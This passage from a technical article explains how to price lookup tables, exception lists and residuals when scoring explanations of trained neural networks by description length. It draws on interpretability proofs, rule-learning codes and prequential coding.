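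Tables of this kind are common among all possible tables. If someone replaced the addition network's answers with random numbers from 0 to 112, the new answers would almost certainly be no more compressible than coin tosses, and an analyst who kept looking for a rule would be wasting time.

Freeborn (2026) holds in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that memorization falls short of understanding. Freeborn requires the total to be shorter than the raw data, which is the same test Wallace and Georgeff use, and a full lookup table fails it. But Freeborn asks whether a network understands something outside itself, whereas ARC asks whether a researcher has explained the network. A network that has memorized random answers understands nothing about them in Freeborn's sense, but a table can still be the best account of what the network does. Freeborn also holds that compression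 is not enough for understanding. An image classifier can compress its training data by relying on the background of each picture, then fail when the backgrounds are different.

In practice, it is hard to know that no shorter explanation exists, because an analyst who uses a table may have missed the rule. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 statement by ARC's executive director, describes the organization's research as a bet that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The research also depends on a riskier bet, that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and the director gives this less than even odds. So when a table is the shortest known explanation of a trained network, the scorer should report it as the best found so far and count its full description length.

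### Tables as brute-force proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure a lookup table in steps of computation instead of bits. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, and used their understanding of these networks to prove lower bounds on accuracy. A brute-force proof, which runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs, gives the exact accuracy but is extremely long.

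| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |

The names "cubic" and "sub-cubic" describe how the work grows with the number of possible input values. For the cubic proof, Gross and colleagues divided the network into three paths and showed that they only had to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers. For the sub-cubic proof, they used their whole account of the mechanism, in which the network attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. This let them cover many small numbers with a single worst-case check.

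The unexplained dimensions are the free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. Brute force leaves $2^{30}$ of them, the number of entries in a complete table with 64 scores for each of $64^4$ inputs. The cubic proof reduces this number by a factor of about 65,000.

A count of operations includes the work of carrying out an instruction, which a count of written symbols would miss. The instruction "run the network on every input" is very short, so a receiver who has the network could treat it as a short explanation. Gross and colleagues measure the full record of the calculation, so every case the brute-force proof checks adds to the total.

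However, operations and accuracy are measured in different units, so they cannot be added. The cubic proof is shorter than brute force and proves less, but these figures are not enough to determine which is better overall. In surprise accounting, both parts are in bits and can be added, which ARC cites as an advantage. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nevertheless recommends compact proofs for assessing the accuracy and simplicity of explanations that researchers have obtained by other methods.

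A weak guarantee also does not prove that the explanation is poor. Where the explanation is approximate, the proof has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues simplified four matrices separately, the resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. ARC estimated the errors instead of bounding them and came much closer to the networks' true accuracy, but no longer had a proof.

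Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found that the standard explanation of modular addition contains a brute-force table. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, they observe that Nanda and colleagues described the inputs and outputs of the network's middle layer, but not how the layer computes the outputs from the inputs. Checking that step meant evaluating the layer on every pair of numbers, which Yip and colleagues call a "null interpretation" because it doesn't explain how the layer works internally.

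They studied a related network that adds modulo 59 and found a description of this step in which each neuron contributes the area of a narrow rectangle. Together, the rectangles approximate the area under a curve built from sines and cosines. This description let them compute an upper limit on the layer's error in time proportional to the number of parameters, without running the layer on all 3,481 pairs. They required only that the limit be smaller than the typical size of the quantity being approximated, so the result confirms the general mechanism more than its exact values.

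Proofs can also separate explanations that predict the same answers. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks trained on operations that generalize modular addition. Under one explanation, neurons respond identically to all elements in a block, so a proof can check one element from each block. For one network, a proof based on this explanation gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy, while a proof based on another explanation that predicts the same answers gave a lower bound of 100%.

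### Data with no redundancy

For modular addition, the table is far longer than the rule because thousands of answers follow from one formula. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) examine data without this redundancy. Their networks memorize which points in a graph are linked. In one type of graph, many separate paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The points have arbitrary labels, so knowing some of the links does not help to predict the others.

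Suppose such a graph has 1,000 paths of ten points each. A table that lists each point's neighbour on the way to the centre takes about 132,900 bits. Once the sender has told the receiver the graph's shape, a code that covers only graphs of that shape can specify the labels in about 109,900 bits. Knowing the shape saves about 17%, whereas the formula for addition saves more than 99.9%.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare two ways a network could store the links. In associative memory, the points have arbitrary internal representations and a matrix serves as a lookup table of links. In geometric memory, the network arranges the representations so that points close together in the graph also have representations close together. They argue that for sparse graphs like this one, the associative table takes at most twice as many bits as the geometric arrangement, and in some versions the same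 number.

The networks nevertheless tended to develop the geometric arrangement, even when trained only on individual links. The geometry was no easier to learn than an associative table, which training could find in two steps on small graphs, compared with about 100 for the geometry. An analyst who chose the simplest account of the stored links might therefore pick the lookup table and be wrong about how the network stores them. The evidence for geometry came from the network's internal representations, where the two ends of a path lay closer to each other than to the ends of other paths. For data like these, the scorer has to require the receiver to recover those representations too, because the links alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

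## Pricing exception lists and stored corrections

An explanation of a trained network often consists of a rule that works for most inputs and a way to correct the rule's errors. This is an exception list if the outputs are discrete, such as the integers from 0 to 112, or a correction to each predicted value if they are continuous, such as activations.

### The price of an exception list

Suppose a network trained on addition modulo 113 answers 100 of the 12,769 pairs wrongly, and the errors have no pattern. To complete the explanation "the network adds modulo 113", the sender has to state how many exceptions there are, which pairs they are and what the network answers for each. For $k$ exceptions among $N$ cases with $V$ possible answers, this takes

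$$\log_2(N+1) + \log_2\binom{N}{k} + k\log_2(V-1) \text{ bits.}$$

The first term has $N+1$ options because the count can be anything from 0 to $N$. The last has $V-1$ options per exception because the receiver already knows the rule's answer is wrong there.

| What the sender states | Bits | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| How many exceptions there are | 13.6 | 0.9% |
| Which pairs they are | 838.7 | 54.7% |
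| What the network answers for them | 680.7 | 44.4% |
| Total | 1,533.1 | 100% |

The exception list is about 48 times as long as the 32-bit formula for addition, even though the formula is right for 99.2% of the pairs. Together they take 1,565 bits, far fewer than the 87,087 bits of the full table.

A scorer who reports only the number of exceptions, or equivalently the accuracy, has counted less than 1% of the list. A scorer who counts the stored answers but not their positions has left out more than half. The second mistake is worse when there are only two possible answers. A receiver who knows where the rule fails then also knows the right answer, so the last term, which covers the stored answers, is zero, and this scorer counts none of the list.

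When all three terms are counted, a useless rule with an exception list saves no bits over the plain table. One such rule for addition is "every answer is 0", which is like saying that every English past tense is *walked*. The addition rule fails on 12,656 pairs, and its list takes 87,096 bits, nine more than the plain table.

Even an empty list takes 13.6 bits in this code, because the receiver has to learn that there are no exceptions. A scorer who expects few exceptions can decide in advance to use a code with shorter codewords for small counts.

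### When another clause pays for itself

Adding one more exception to a list of $k$ lengthens it by

$$\log_2\frac{N-k}{k+1} + \log_2(V-1) \text{ bits.}$$

The first exception takes 20.4 bits, the 101st about 13.8, and the 1,001st only 10.4, because each exception is less surprising when there are many.

This gives a test for whether to extend the rule. In the notation with four bits per symbol, a clause of 12 symbols takes 48 bits. Removing three exceptions from the list of 100 saves about 41 bits and removing four saves about 55, so the clause has to remove a net of at least four. Suppose the clause is "if the two numbers are equal, the answer is 0", and it correctly describes 40 of the 100 exceptions. It also gives the wrong answer for 72 pairs that the original rule had right, so the list grows by 32 entries.

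A clause can also shorten the code by narrowing down where the exceptions are, even if it doesn't predict any answers. If all 100 exceptions have one of two first numbers, the sender can name those two numbers in 12.6 bits. The exceptions then lie among 226 pairs instead of 12,769, so specifying which pairs are exceptions takes about 220 bits instead of 839. Encoding the wrong answers still takes 681 bits.

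### Exception lists in rule learning

Machine learning researchers have dealt with these charges since the 1980s. In *Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Quinlan and Rivest (1989) considered a sender and a receiver who both have a table of objects and their attributes. Only the sender knows each object's class. The sender transmits a decision tree, which sorts the objects into groups by their attributes and assigns each group a default class. An exception list for each group corrects the defaults. With two classes, each list needs only the number of exceptions and their positions.

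Their example has 14 Saturday mornings, described by four weather attributes and labelled P or N according to whether they suit some activity. Their code gives these totals:

| Tree | Tree bits | Exception bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every morning is P | 2.00 | 13.97 | 15.97 |
| One question, about humidity | 7.00 | 11.94 | 18.94 |
| Three questions, no errors | 18.17 | 5.59 | 23.75 |

The perfect tree has the longest total. It uses 5.59 bits for exceptions even though it has none, because the receiver must learn that each of its five groups has no exceptions. The humidity question adds five bits to the tree and removes about two from the exceptions. Quinlan and Rivest conclude that, with so little data, no question saves as many bits as it adds. Sending the 14 labels plainly takes 14 bits, so none of these trees counts as an explanation under Wallace and Georgeff's definition.

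The same code gives a long description to a tree that acts as a lookup table. A question about the row number would put each morning in its own group and classify all of them correctly. But a question with $v$ possible answers, chosen from $A$ available attributes, adds $\log_2 A + 2v - 1$ bits to the tree. With row number as a fifth attribute, the tree alone would take about 31 bits.

When there are more than two classes, Quinlan and Rivest suggest naming the most common class among the exceptions, then listing the exceptions that belong to other classes. If 90 of the addition network's 100 wrong answers were the same number, this method would reduce the bits for their contents from 681 to about 125.

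They also describe an equivalent code, due to Rissanen, that has no list. The sender goes through the cases in order and says whether each is an exception. After $t$ cases with $s$ exceptions, the receiver expects the next case to be an exception with probability $(s+1)/(t+2)$. Multiplying these probabilities over all $N$ cases gives

$$\frac{k!\,(N-k)!}{(N+1)!} = \frac{1}{(N+1)\binom{N}{k}},$$

which corresponds to exactly the same number of bits as stating the count and the positions. An analyst therefore can't avoid the charge by replacing the list with a prequential code of this kind.

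In *Coding Decision Trees*, Wallace and Patrick (1993) found an error in the derivation of the message lengths, though the error didn't affect which tree the method selected. They also proposed more efficient codes for trees with more than two branches per question and for the classes at the leaves.

A further difficulty arose when learners used one exception list for a whole set of rules, because such a list has the same length whether the errors are all false positives (cases the rules wrongly include), all false negatives (cases they wrongly leave out) or a mixture. In *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Categorical Theories*, Quinlan (1994) reported that a common way of applying the principle could produce theories that predict poorly, and that a simple additional bias helped. In *MDL and Categorical Theories (Continued)*, Quinlan (1995) replaced this improvised bias with a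 new code, which slightly improved accuracy across 25 data sets. The documentation of *RuleStats*, part of the Weka machine-learning library, shows that the code takes the two kinds of error as separate inputs, along with the share of errors that the receiver expects to be false positives.

Cohen (1995), in *Fast Effective Rule Induction*, used Quinlan's code in RIPPER, a program that adds rules one at a time and stops when the total length of the rules and exceptions is more than 64 bits above the shortest total so far. It then deletes any rule whose removal shortens the total. An earlier program stopped at the first rule that seemed to be wrong more than half the time, so it often stopped too soon when a concept needed many rules that each covered few cases.

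To pick out $k$ of $n$ items, Cohen charges

$$k\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (n-k)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p} \text{ bits,}$$

where $p$ is the proportion the receiver expects. For the 100 exceptions to addition, this gives 843 bits if the receiver expects exactly 100, slightly more than the 839 bits calculated earlier. If the receiver expects errors on 5% of the pairs, it gives 1,370. The value of $p$ therefore has to come from shared knowledge or appear in the message.

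### Why rule learners weight the two parts

Cohen multiplies the length of the rules by 0.5 to allow for redundancy among the attributes. Quinlan and Rivest also tried unequal weights. On two of their six data sets, their trees were too small and predicted new cases badly. Doubling the weight of the exceptions reduced the error rate from 17.9% to 11.5% on one and from 20.5% to 13.5% on the other, although they had little theory to justify the doubling.

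A weighted sum of the two parts' lengths can help a program predict, but it is not the length of a message. For the addition network, a clause in the rule that names one pair and the network's answer takes about 20.4 bits. If the rule's bits are given half weight, the clause adds only 10.2 to the score, less than the 13.8 bits for another entry in the exception list. An analyst could therefore improve the score by moving exceptions into the rule, without finding any regularity.

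Pfahringer, in *Compression-Based Pruning of Decision Lists*, went further and stopped counting the bits needed to state the rules. When the total included those bits, pruning a list of rules raised the error rate on a soybean data set from 7.8% to 27.8%. Without them, the error rate stayed close to that of the original list, and across most data sets the pruned lists were about half as complex. Pfahringer gives two reasons why this did not lead to ever larger lists: the search started from a finished list and could only shorten it, and even a rule with no errors added a few bits for stating the class frequencies among its cases. Neither is enough to prevent the problem when a scorer has to compare explanations of arbitrary size.

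More recent rule lists don't encode exceptions separately. In *Robust rules for prediction and description*, Manuel Proenca (2021) attaches a probability distribution to each rule, so an unexpected label takes more bits than an expected one. The code also uses bits to encode every choice in the rule. For example, one rule picks out heavy cars that travel at most 8 kilometres per litre in the city. It takes 16.08 bits to state, of which 7.09 specify which two of the 17 variables it uses. According to Proenca and van Leeuwen, choosing rules by minimum description length avoids settings that the analyst has to tune, such as Cohen's 64 bits and factor of 0.5.

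A two-part code can still leave out the bits for the rules if somebody moves the rules into shared knowledge. Experts sometimes select good rules from an earlier list and add them to the data as new attributes. Opdam, in a Leiden thesis, warns that the model's length then no longer corrects for the number of rules the search has tried, so the new lists may become too complex. An attribute that marked the addition network's 100 exceptions would save 839 bits in the same way.

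### Override tables in game-playing networks

Some networks contain an exception list that their builder added deliberately. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, Garrido Merchán (2026) had the AI model Claude Sonnet 5 set every weight of ten game-playing networks without training them. Most of the networks rank moves by a few tactical conditions, such as completing a line or blocking the opponent. For games small enough to check completely, Claude could compare the networks' choices with optimal play and store the right move wherever they were wrong. Garrido Merchán calls these stored moves an override table and proves that the smallest table that works contains exactly the positions where the conditions fail.

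Garrido Merchán measures these tables in entries. The exception-list formula converts them to bits, with the network's possible outputs as $V$:

| Game | Positions | Possible outputs | Overrides | Override list, bits | Full table, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nim, three piles | 512 | 24 | 0 | 9 | 2,348 |
| Wythoff's game | 64 | 22 | 57 | 286 | 285 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 9 | 80 | 828 | 14,328 |
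| Dots and Boxes, 2×2 | 4,095 | 12 | 556 | 4,276 | 14,680 |
| Connect Four, 4×5 | 104,399 | 4 | 751 | 7,627 | 208,798 |
| Othello, 4×4 | 45,387 | 16 | 2,537 | 24,033 | 181,548 |

Both columns of bits are upper estimates, because a receiver who knows the rules can exclude illegal moves and because several moves may be equally good. Neither column includes the tactical conditions.

The number of entries in an exception list is only a rough guide to its length in bits. Connect Four needs 35% more overrides than Dots and Boxes, but its overrides take 78% more bits, mainly because there are many more positions to choose from. The network stores each Connect Four position as a 40-bit pattern, or 30,040 bits for all 751. A receiver who can use the rules of the game to list the reachable positions needs only 6,420 bits to identify those 751.

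The table for Dots and Boxes is large because the obvious rule of completing a box whenever possible is sometimes wrong. It can be better to leave a box and force the opponent into a worse position. In a separate attempt, Claude Opus 5 chose different conditions and needed 367 overrides, which take 3,058 bits. Its version is the shorter explanation of optimal play if its conditions take fewer than 1,218 more bits to state than the other version's.

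In Nim, the network can exactly compute the arithmetic rule that identifies the winning moves. Wythoff's game also has an arithmetic rule, but it depends on the golden ratio, which is irrational. Garrido Merchán argues that no network of fixed size built from these parts can compute it for piles of every size. The model therefore stored a move for each of the 57 positions from which the player can avoid losing, making the list as long as a full table. The rule would fit on one line in a notation with square roots and rounding, so the 286 bits depend on the parts available to the builder as well as on the game.

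Chess endgames gave the sharpest contrast between accuracy and description length. With a king and rook against a lone king, Claude Opus 5's tactical conditions could force checkmate from 8.66% of the 175,168 positions. Claude Opus 5 also built a version that looks up moves in a precomputed table, which forced checkmate from all of them. With 128 possible outputs, each move takes 7 bits, so a table for those positions takes about 1.2 million bits. A score based on accuracy alone does not include the size of the table.

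### Corrections to numerical predictions

An exception list is unsuitable for activations or output scores, because a predicted number is almost never exactly right and nearly every case would be an exception. The sender can instead transmit the residual for every value, rounded to some step size $d$. Suppose the residuals follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The probability of a particular rounded residual $r$ is about $d$ times the height of the curve at $r$, so its code length is

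$$\log_2\frac{s\sqrt{2\pi}}{d} + \frac{r^2}{2s^2}\log_2 e.$$

The average of $r^2$ is $s^2$, so the second term averages $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 e$ and the cost per value is

$$\log_2\frac{s\sqrt{2\pi e}}{d} \text{ bits.}$$

The square root is about 4.13. If the step is a hundredth of the spread, each residual takes 8.7 bits. The 8 bits assumed earlier for each of the addition network's output scores correspond to a step of about 1/62 of their spread. The formula works well when the spread is at least as large as the step, but gives too few bits when the spread is much smaller.

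Researchers often report the share of the variance that an explanation accounts for, written $R^2$. The residuals then have a spread of $s\sqrt{1-R^2}$, where $s$ is now the spread of the original values. Subtracting the two costs gives the saving per value:

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-R^2} \text{ bits.}$$

The step size cancels out. For the 1,442,897 scores that the addition network computes over all pairs, the formula gives:

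| Share of variance explained | Bits saved per score | Bits left per score | Bits left in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 8.00 | 11.54 million |
| 50% | 0.50 | 7.50 | 10.82 million |
| 90% | 1.66 | 6.34 | 9.15 million |
| 99% | 3.32 | 4.68 | 6.75 million |
| 99.9% | 4.98 | 3.02 | 4.35 million |

An explanation that accounts for 99% of the variance leaves 58% of the bits in the residual. The same gain in explained variance also saves more bits when the share explained is already high. Raising the share from 50% to 50.1% saves about 2,100 bits over all the scores, whereas raising it from 99% to 99.1% saves about 110,000. A new component that takes 10,000 bits to state is worth adding in the second case but not in the first.

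Manuel Proenca uses normal distributions to extend rule lists to numerical data. In a set of 197 cars, prices average $13,000 with a standard deviation of $8,000. One rule selects 45 economical petrol cars, whose prices average $7,000 with a standard deviation of $1,000. If prices are recorded to the nearest thousand dollars, coding these 45 with their own average and standard deviation instead of those of the full set saves about 2.7 bits per car, or 120 bits in all. This is well over the number of bits needed to encode the rule, roughly 16, and its two extra numbers.

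A single $R^2$ for many values can give the wrong estimate of the bits saved. Suppose two scores have equal variance, and a model explains 99% of the variance in one and none in the other. Their combined $R^2$ is 49.5%, which suggests a saving of 0.49 bits per score. Calculating the saving separately for each score gives an average of 1.66 bits.

Outliers cause a similar problem, and an exception list can solve it. Suppose 99% of the residuals have a spread of 1 and the rest have a spread of 20. Coding them all with one Gaussian takes about 1.16 bits per value more than if every residual had a spread of 1. If the sender lists which values are outliers and uses a wider Gaussian for those, the excess falls to about 0.12 bits per value, two thirds of which goes to identifying the outliers.

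Any explanation becomes exact once its residual is added back. For example, the explanation "every score is zero" leaves a residual equal to the scores themselves, and the two together reproduce the addition network's output to the chosen precision. If we don't count the residual's bits, this explanation takes a few bits and has no error, but counting them brings the total to 11.54 million bits, the same as sending the scores with no explanation. We must also count the bits for a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, and for the leftover weight components and error nodes that make some decompositions and circuits exact.

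## Testing on unseen cases as a substitute for the charge

An analyst might object that this accounting is unnecessary, because a lookup table contains no rule and so should fail on any case its builder never saw. The scorer could instead set some cases aside before anyone fits an explanation, test every explanation on those cases and ignore how long the explanations are.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a spurious decomposition of a network's weights that testing on unseen inputs would catch. For each training input, the analyst makes up a separate weight component that gives the right output, and marks all the other components as unimportant on that input. The result, which Bushnaq and colleagues call "a giant lookup table" of the training data, reproduces every training output, and the analyst can build it without looking inside the network. It fails on new inputs because it has no components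 for them.

### Where the test works

For the addition network, a table of the 3,830 training pairs doesn't contain the held-out answers, so they must be guessed, with one chance in 113 of getting each right. The chance of guessing three correctly is one in 1.4 million, while the rule gives the correct answer for every held-out pair.

If the analyst fixes the explanation before seeing the held-out cases, the explanation can't contain information about them. It then counts as shared knowledge for those cases, so the analyst can ignore its length and measure only the data bits.

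This argument covers prediction only. "The network adds modulo 113" and the same sentence followed by a thousand irrelevant clauses predict held-out pairs equally well. The argument also fails if the analyst reuses the held-out cases, because choosing between explanations by their held-out scores puts information about those cases into the choice.

### When no case is unseen

The addition network has 12,769 possible inputs, ARC's circuit has 256, and three-pile Nim has 512 positions. A complete table for any of these already contains every case the scorer could pick for a test.

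The scorer can hide some of the pairs while the analyst works, but this only restricts how the analyst finds an explanation. Someone who receives a finished table and a finished formula can't tell which pairs their builders looked at, and both give the right answer everywhere. The table is still 87,087 bits long, while the formula is 32.

### When the network has memorized the facts

Suppose again that a network adds correctly except on 100 pairs with no pattern, and that the scorer holds out 30% of all pairs. About 30 of the exceptions will be held out, and an analyst can't list those without seeing them. The analyst can list the other 70, but the rule gets about 99.2% of the held-out pairs right with or without that list, so an accurate description of 70 things the network does earns no credit. If a network had memorized only unrelated facts, even a correct account of the facts the analyst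 had seen would fail on the rest.

Networks can memorize a great deal. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers on random strings, which contain no rule to learn, and found that the networks stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling each parameter's precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

Ordinary text also contains general patterns, so Morris and colleagues compare the network with a larger reference model trained on much more text. They count a string as memorized only to the extent that the network gives it a shorter code than the reference model does. This helps separate stored answers from computed ones, which Song and Ye's measure does not distinguish.

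### When each test case gets its own explanation

Analysts often explain a network's output on one prompt by searching for a small set of parts that is enough to produce it. If they repeat the search for every test prompt, they fit the explanation to the cases meant to test it. For example, if they chose five frequencies anew for each addition pair, the explanation could look accurate on any number of new pairs, even though it is longer than the full table.

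Bushnaq and colleagues gave their small language model an opening angle bracket followed by "u, v", and it assigned the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. In one search, they looked for parts of the model that would predict the bracket with everything else switched off, and found a set of 14. The prediction failed completely when an adversarial procedure chose which of the discarded parts to switch back on, and how strongly. A search that allowed for such interference kept 158 parts.

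Testing for interference exposed the weakness of the 14-part explanation. Testing more prompts would not have exposed it if each prompt had its own search. The interference test also rules out the made-up lookup table without held-out data, because a component made for one input would disturb the output on another. The scorer must still charge for the choice of parts on every prompt.

### Prequential coding step by step

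A prequential code treats every case as a held-out case once, and measures the result in bits. It works as follows:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a learning procedure, including its starting state and any random numbers it uses. Both have the inputs, but only the sender has the answers.
2. The learner assigns a probability to each possible answer for the next input. If the true answer has probability $p$, the sender transmits it in $-\log_2 p$ bits.
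3. Both sides train their copies of the learner on that answer.
4. They repeat the last two steps until no cases remain.

The receiver ends up with all the answers and an exact copy of the trained model, although the sender never transmitted a parameter.

Suppose there are eight inputs, numbered 0 to 7, and each answer is a number from 0 to 3. Writing out the answers directly takes two bits each, or 16 bits in total. A storing learner stores every answer it has received and gives all four answers equal probability on a new input. A rule learner starts with probability 1/2 on "there is no pattern" and 1/8 on each of four rules of the form "add $c$ to the input, modulo 4". After each answer, it drops the rules that were wrong and updates the probabilities of the remaining possibilities.

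| Case | Storing learner, any answers | Rule learner, answers follow a rule | Rule learner, random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.68 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.23 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.07 | 2 |
| 5 to 8 | 8 | 0.02 | 8 |
| Total bits | 16 | 3.00 | 17 |

After the first answer, only one rule fits, and it is as likely as "no pattern". If the rule is right, the second answer has probability $\frac12 + \frac12 \cdot \frac14 = \frac58$ and takes 0.68 bits. In the last column, the second answer contradicts the rule and takes three bits, and the learner guesses from then on.

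The total of three bits equals the number a two-part code with the same starting probabilities would use to state the rule, one to say that there is a pattern and two to specify $c$. The storing learner's 16 bits are the length of the table. The sender transmits each stored answer at its full length before the learner can memorize it. Further training on the same cases can reduce the error on them to zero, but it can't reduce the number of bits already sent.

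The code therefore works in situations where a single held-out test fails. It can handle a finite set of cases because each case is unseen when its turn comes. Memorized facts add to the code length instead of counting as failures. Fitting a new explanation to each case doesn't help, because the prediction has to come before the answer. If the sender uses the answer to choose the parts, the message must include that choice.

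The sender and receiver share the learner in advance, so a table or rule in it can go uncharged, just as one in the decoder can. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) states that the prequential length is an upper bound on the data's complexity only after one adds the length of the learning algorithm.

### What the learning curve reveals about the model

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, showed how much this code matters for neural networks. They measured the bits needed to send the labels of two standard image collections, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (50,000 small photographs), to someone who already has the images:

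| Code | MNIST, kilobits | CIFAR-10, kilobits |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The variational code saves bits by stating the weights only approximately. The two-part figures include only the weights, yet they already far exceed the length of the labels. The prequential code shows that the networks had found patterns that save more bits than it takes to describe them, although the two-part figures alone would suggest otherwise.

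Networks can also reach 100% training accuracy on randomly chosen labels. Blier and Ollivier point out that such labels, like coin tosses, are almost impossible to compress.

Poor early predictions can make a prequential code too long. The best CIFAR-10 network did better than uniform guessing on new images after training on about 1,000, but needed about 5,000 to make up for its early losses. Blier and Ollivier reduced these losses by switching between models as the data accumulated.

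To estimate how many bits went into the model, one can subtract the bits that the final model would need for the data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the result as the area under the loss curve above its final level. It matters which data the final model has to encode:

- **Regret** subtracts the final model's code length for the training cases themselves.
- **Excess description length**, defined in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtracts its code length for the same number of new cases.

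In the example with eight inputs, the storing learner ends up needing no bits for the old answers but 16 for eight new ones. Its regret is 16 bits and its excess description length is zero. For the rule learner, when the answers follow a rule, both are three bits. It follows from the two definitions that

$$\text{regret} - \text{excess description length} = n\,(\text{test loss} - \text{training loss}),$$

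where $n$ is the number of training cases and losses are in bits per case. This difference measures what the model has learned about its training set that doesn't carry over to new cases. It is 16 bits for the storing learner and zero for the rule learner. All these quantities depend on the training algorithm and the order of the cases, so a scorer should keep both the same in every comparison.

Finzi and colleagues consider the area under the curve only a rough estimate of model bits because it is the difference between two upper limits, which need not itself be an upper limit. Even if a program of that length for the model exists, it may also take too long to run. They also use a stricter method, requential coding, in which a student network learns from artificial data generated by a teacher network. The code length depends roughly on how much the teacher's and student's predictions differ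 at each step, and not on the randomness of the data. This gives an explicit code for the student with a known running time. Requential coding typically takes two to ten times as long to compute as the prequential estimates, which are usually several times larger, but the two methods rank data sets similarly.

### The 2026 regret theorem

Blier and Ollivier interpreted the gap between the prequential length and the final model's loss as the information in the trained parameters, but did not prove it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, supply a theorem. Let $X$ be the training inputs, $Y$ their labels, $\theta$ the trained parameters and $R$ the regret. Under a condition explained below, the average regret satisfies

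$$\mathbb{E}[R] \ge H(\theta \mid X) - H(\theta \mid X, Y) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)].$$

$H(\theta \mid X)$ is the average number of bits needed to specify the parameters to someone who knows the inputs and how likely the training algorithm is to produce each set of parameters. The next term subtracts bits that come only from randomness in training, and is zero if training is deterministic. The last term is the average number of bits wasted because the prequential predictions $Q$ differ from the true label probabilities $P$. This term is never negative, so the average regret is at least the average description length of the parameters.

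The condition requires the final network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as would an ideal observer who infers them from the inputs and the trained parameters. This is easy to satisfy when the network fits its data closely and many different sets of labels would have led to the same parameters. The condition fails when the network underfits. It can also fail under strong memorization, when the parameters almost identify the labels, so the theorem is least secure for the networks that most resemble lookup tables. An ideal table that gives every stored answer probability one still satisfies the condition. With random labels, the storing learner's regret and its parameter length are both exactly 16 bits. Nobody can check the condition directly for real networks.

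The theorem also assumes a particular code for the parameters, based on how often training would produce them, so the resulting length can't be compared directly with the 32-bit length of a formula in another notation.

Yang and colleagues then derive a limit on test error for a fixed pool of examples divided at random into $m$ for training and $n$ for testing. For deterministic training, this limit is too weak to exclude any test result. The code behind it must also specify the division, so the limit excludes only outcomes with a probability below $1/\binom{m+n}{m}$. If a network is wrong on exactly $n$ examples in the pool, the probability that a random division puts all of them in the test set equals this threshold, so the limit allows a network to be right on every training example and wrong on every test example.

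Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. On CIFAR-10, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test and training loss, compared with 0.25 for an earlier measure of the information in the parameters. Part of this correlation follows from the equation above, because regret per case equals excess description length per case plus that same gap. On CIFAR-100, three badly underfitted networks had negative regret, and a negative number can't be an upper limit on a code length.

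Yang and colleagues conclude that regret is a practical measure of a network's complexity, can be computed without held-out data, and tracks generalization. Their results support these conclusions for image classifiers that fit their training data well. They leave transformers and language data to future work.

### Counting the bits that belong to particular cases

When researchers know exactly how the data were generated, they can measure a trained network's memory of particular cases without replaying its training. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, did this with an artificial language of 60 words, ten in each of six categories (A, B, C, D, E and U). Every string has a five-word core, made of one word from each of the categories A to E in that order, and a U word either before or after the core.

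There are 100,000 possible cores. Wang and colleagues used 50,000 for training and held out 5,000 for testing. With ten U words and two positions for each, the training cores gave a million strings. A predictor's code length for a string then depends on what it knows:

| Knowledge | Calculation | Bits per string |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 60 words | $6\log_2 60$ | 35.44 |
| The grammar | $\log_2(2 \times 10^6)$ | 20.93 |
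| The grammar and the list of training cores | $\log_2 10^6$ | 19.93 |

Wang and colleagues use the first two figures as baselines. Knowing the grammar perfectly saves 14.51 bits per string. If a network averages less than 20.93 bits per training string, they attribute the difference to memorization of those particular strings.

The third figure follows from their design and shows that this difference can average at most one bit per string. A list specifying which half of the cores appeared in training takes about 99,991 bits. Because each core appears in 20 strings, the list saves a million bits over the whole training set, about ten times its length. In a two-part code for those strings, the best explanation would therefore include the list.

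Wang and colleagues trained transformers of three sizes for a million steps each. Early in training, the code lengths for training and held-out strings fell together towards 20.93 bits in all three. In the smallest network, both then stayed close to that level. In the medium network, the code lengths fell below it for training strings and rose above it for held-out strings, and this divergence was much stronger in the largest network. By the end, a typical held-out string had a longer code than about 88% of the training strings in the medium network and almost all of them in the largest. The pattern was the same in three repetitions with different random seeds.

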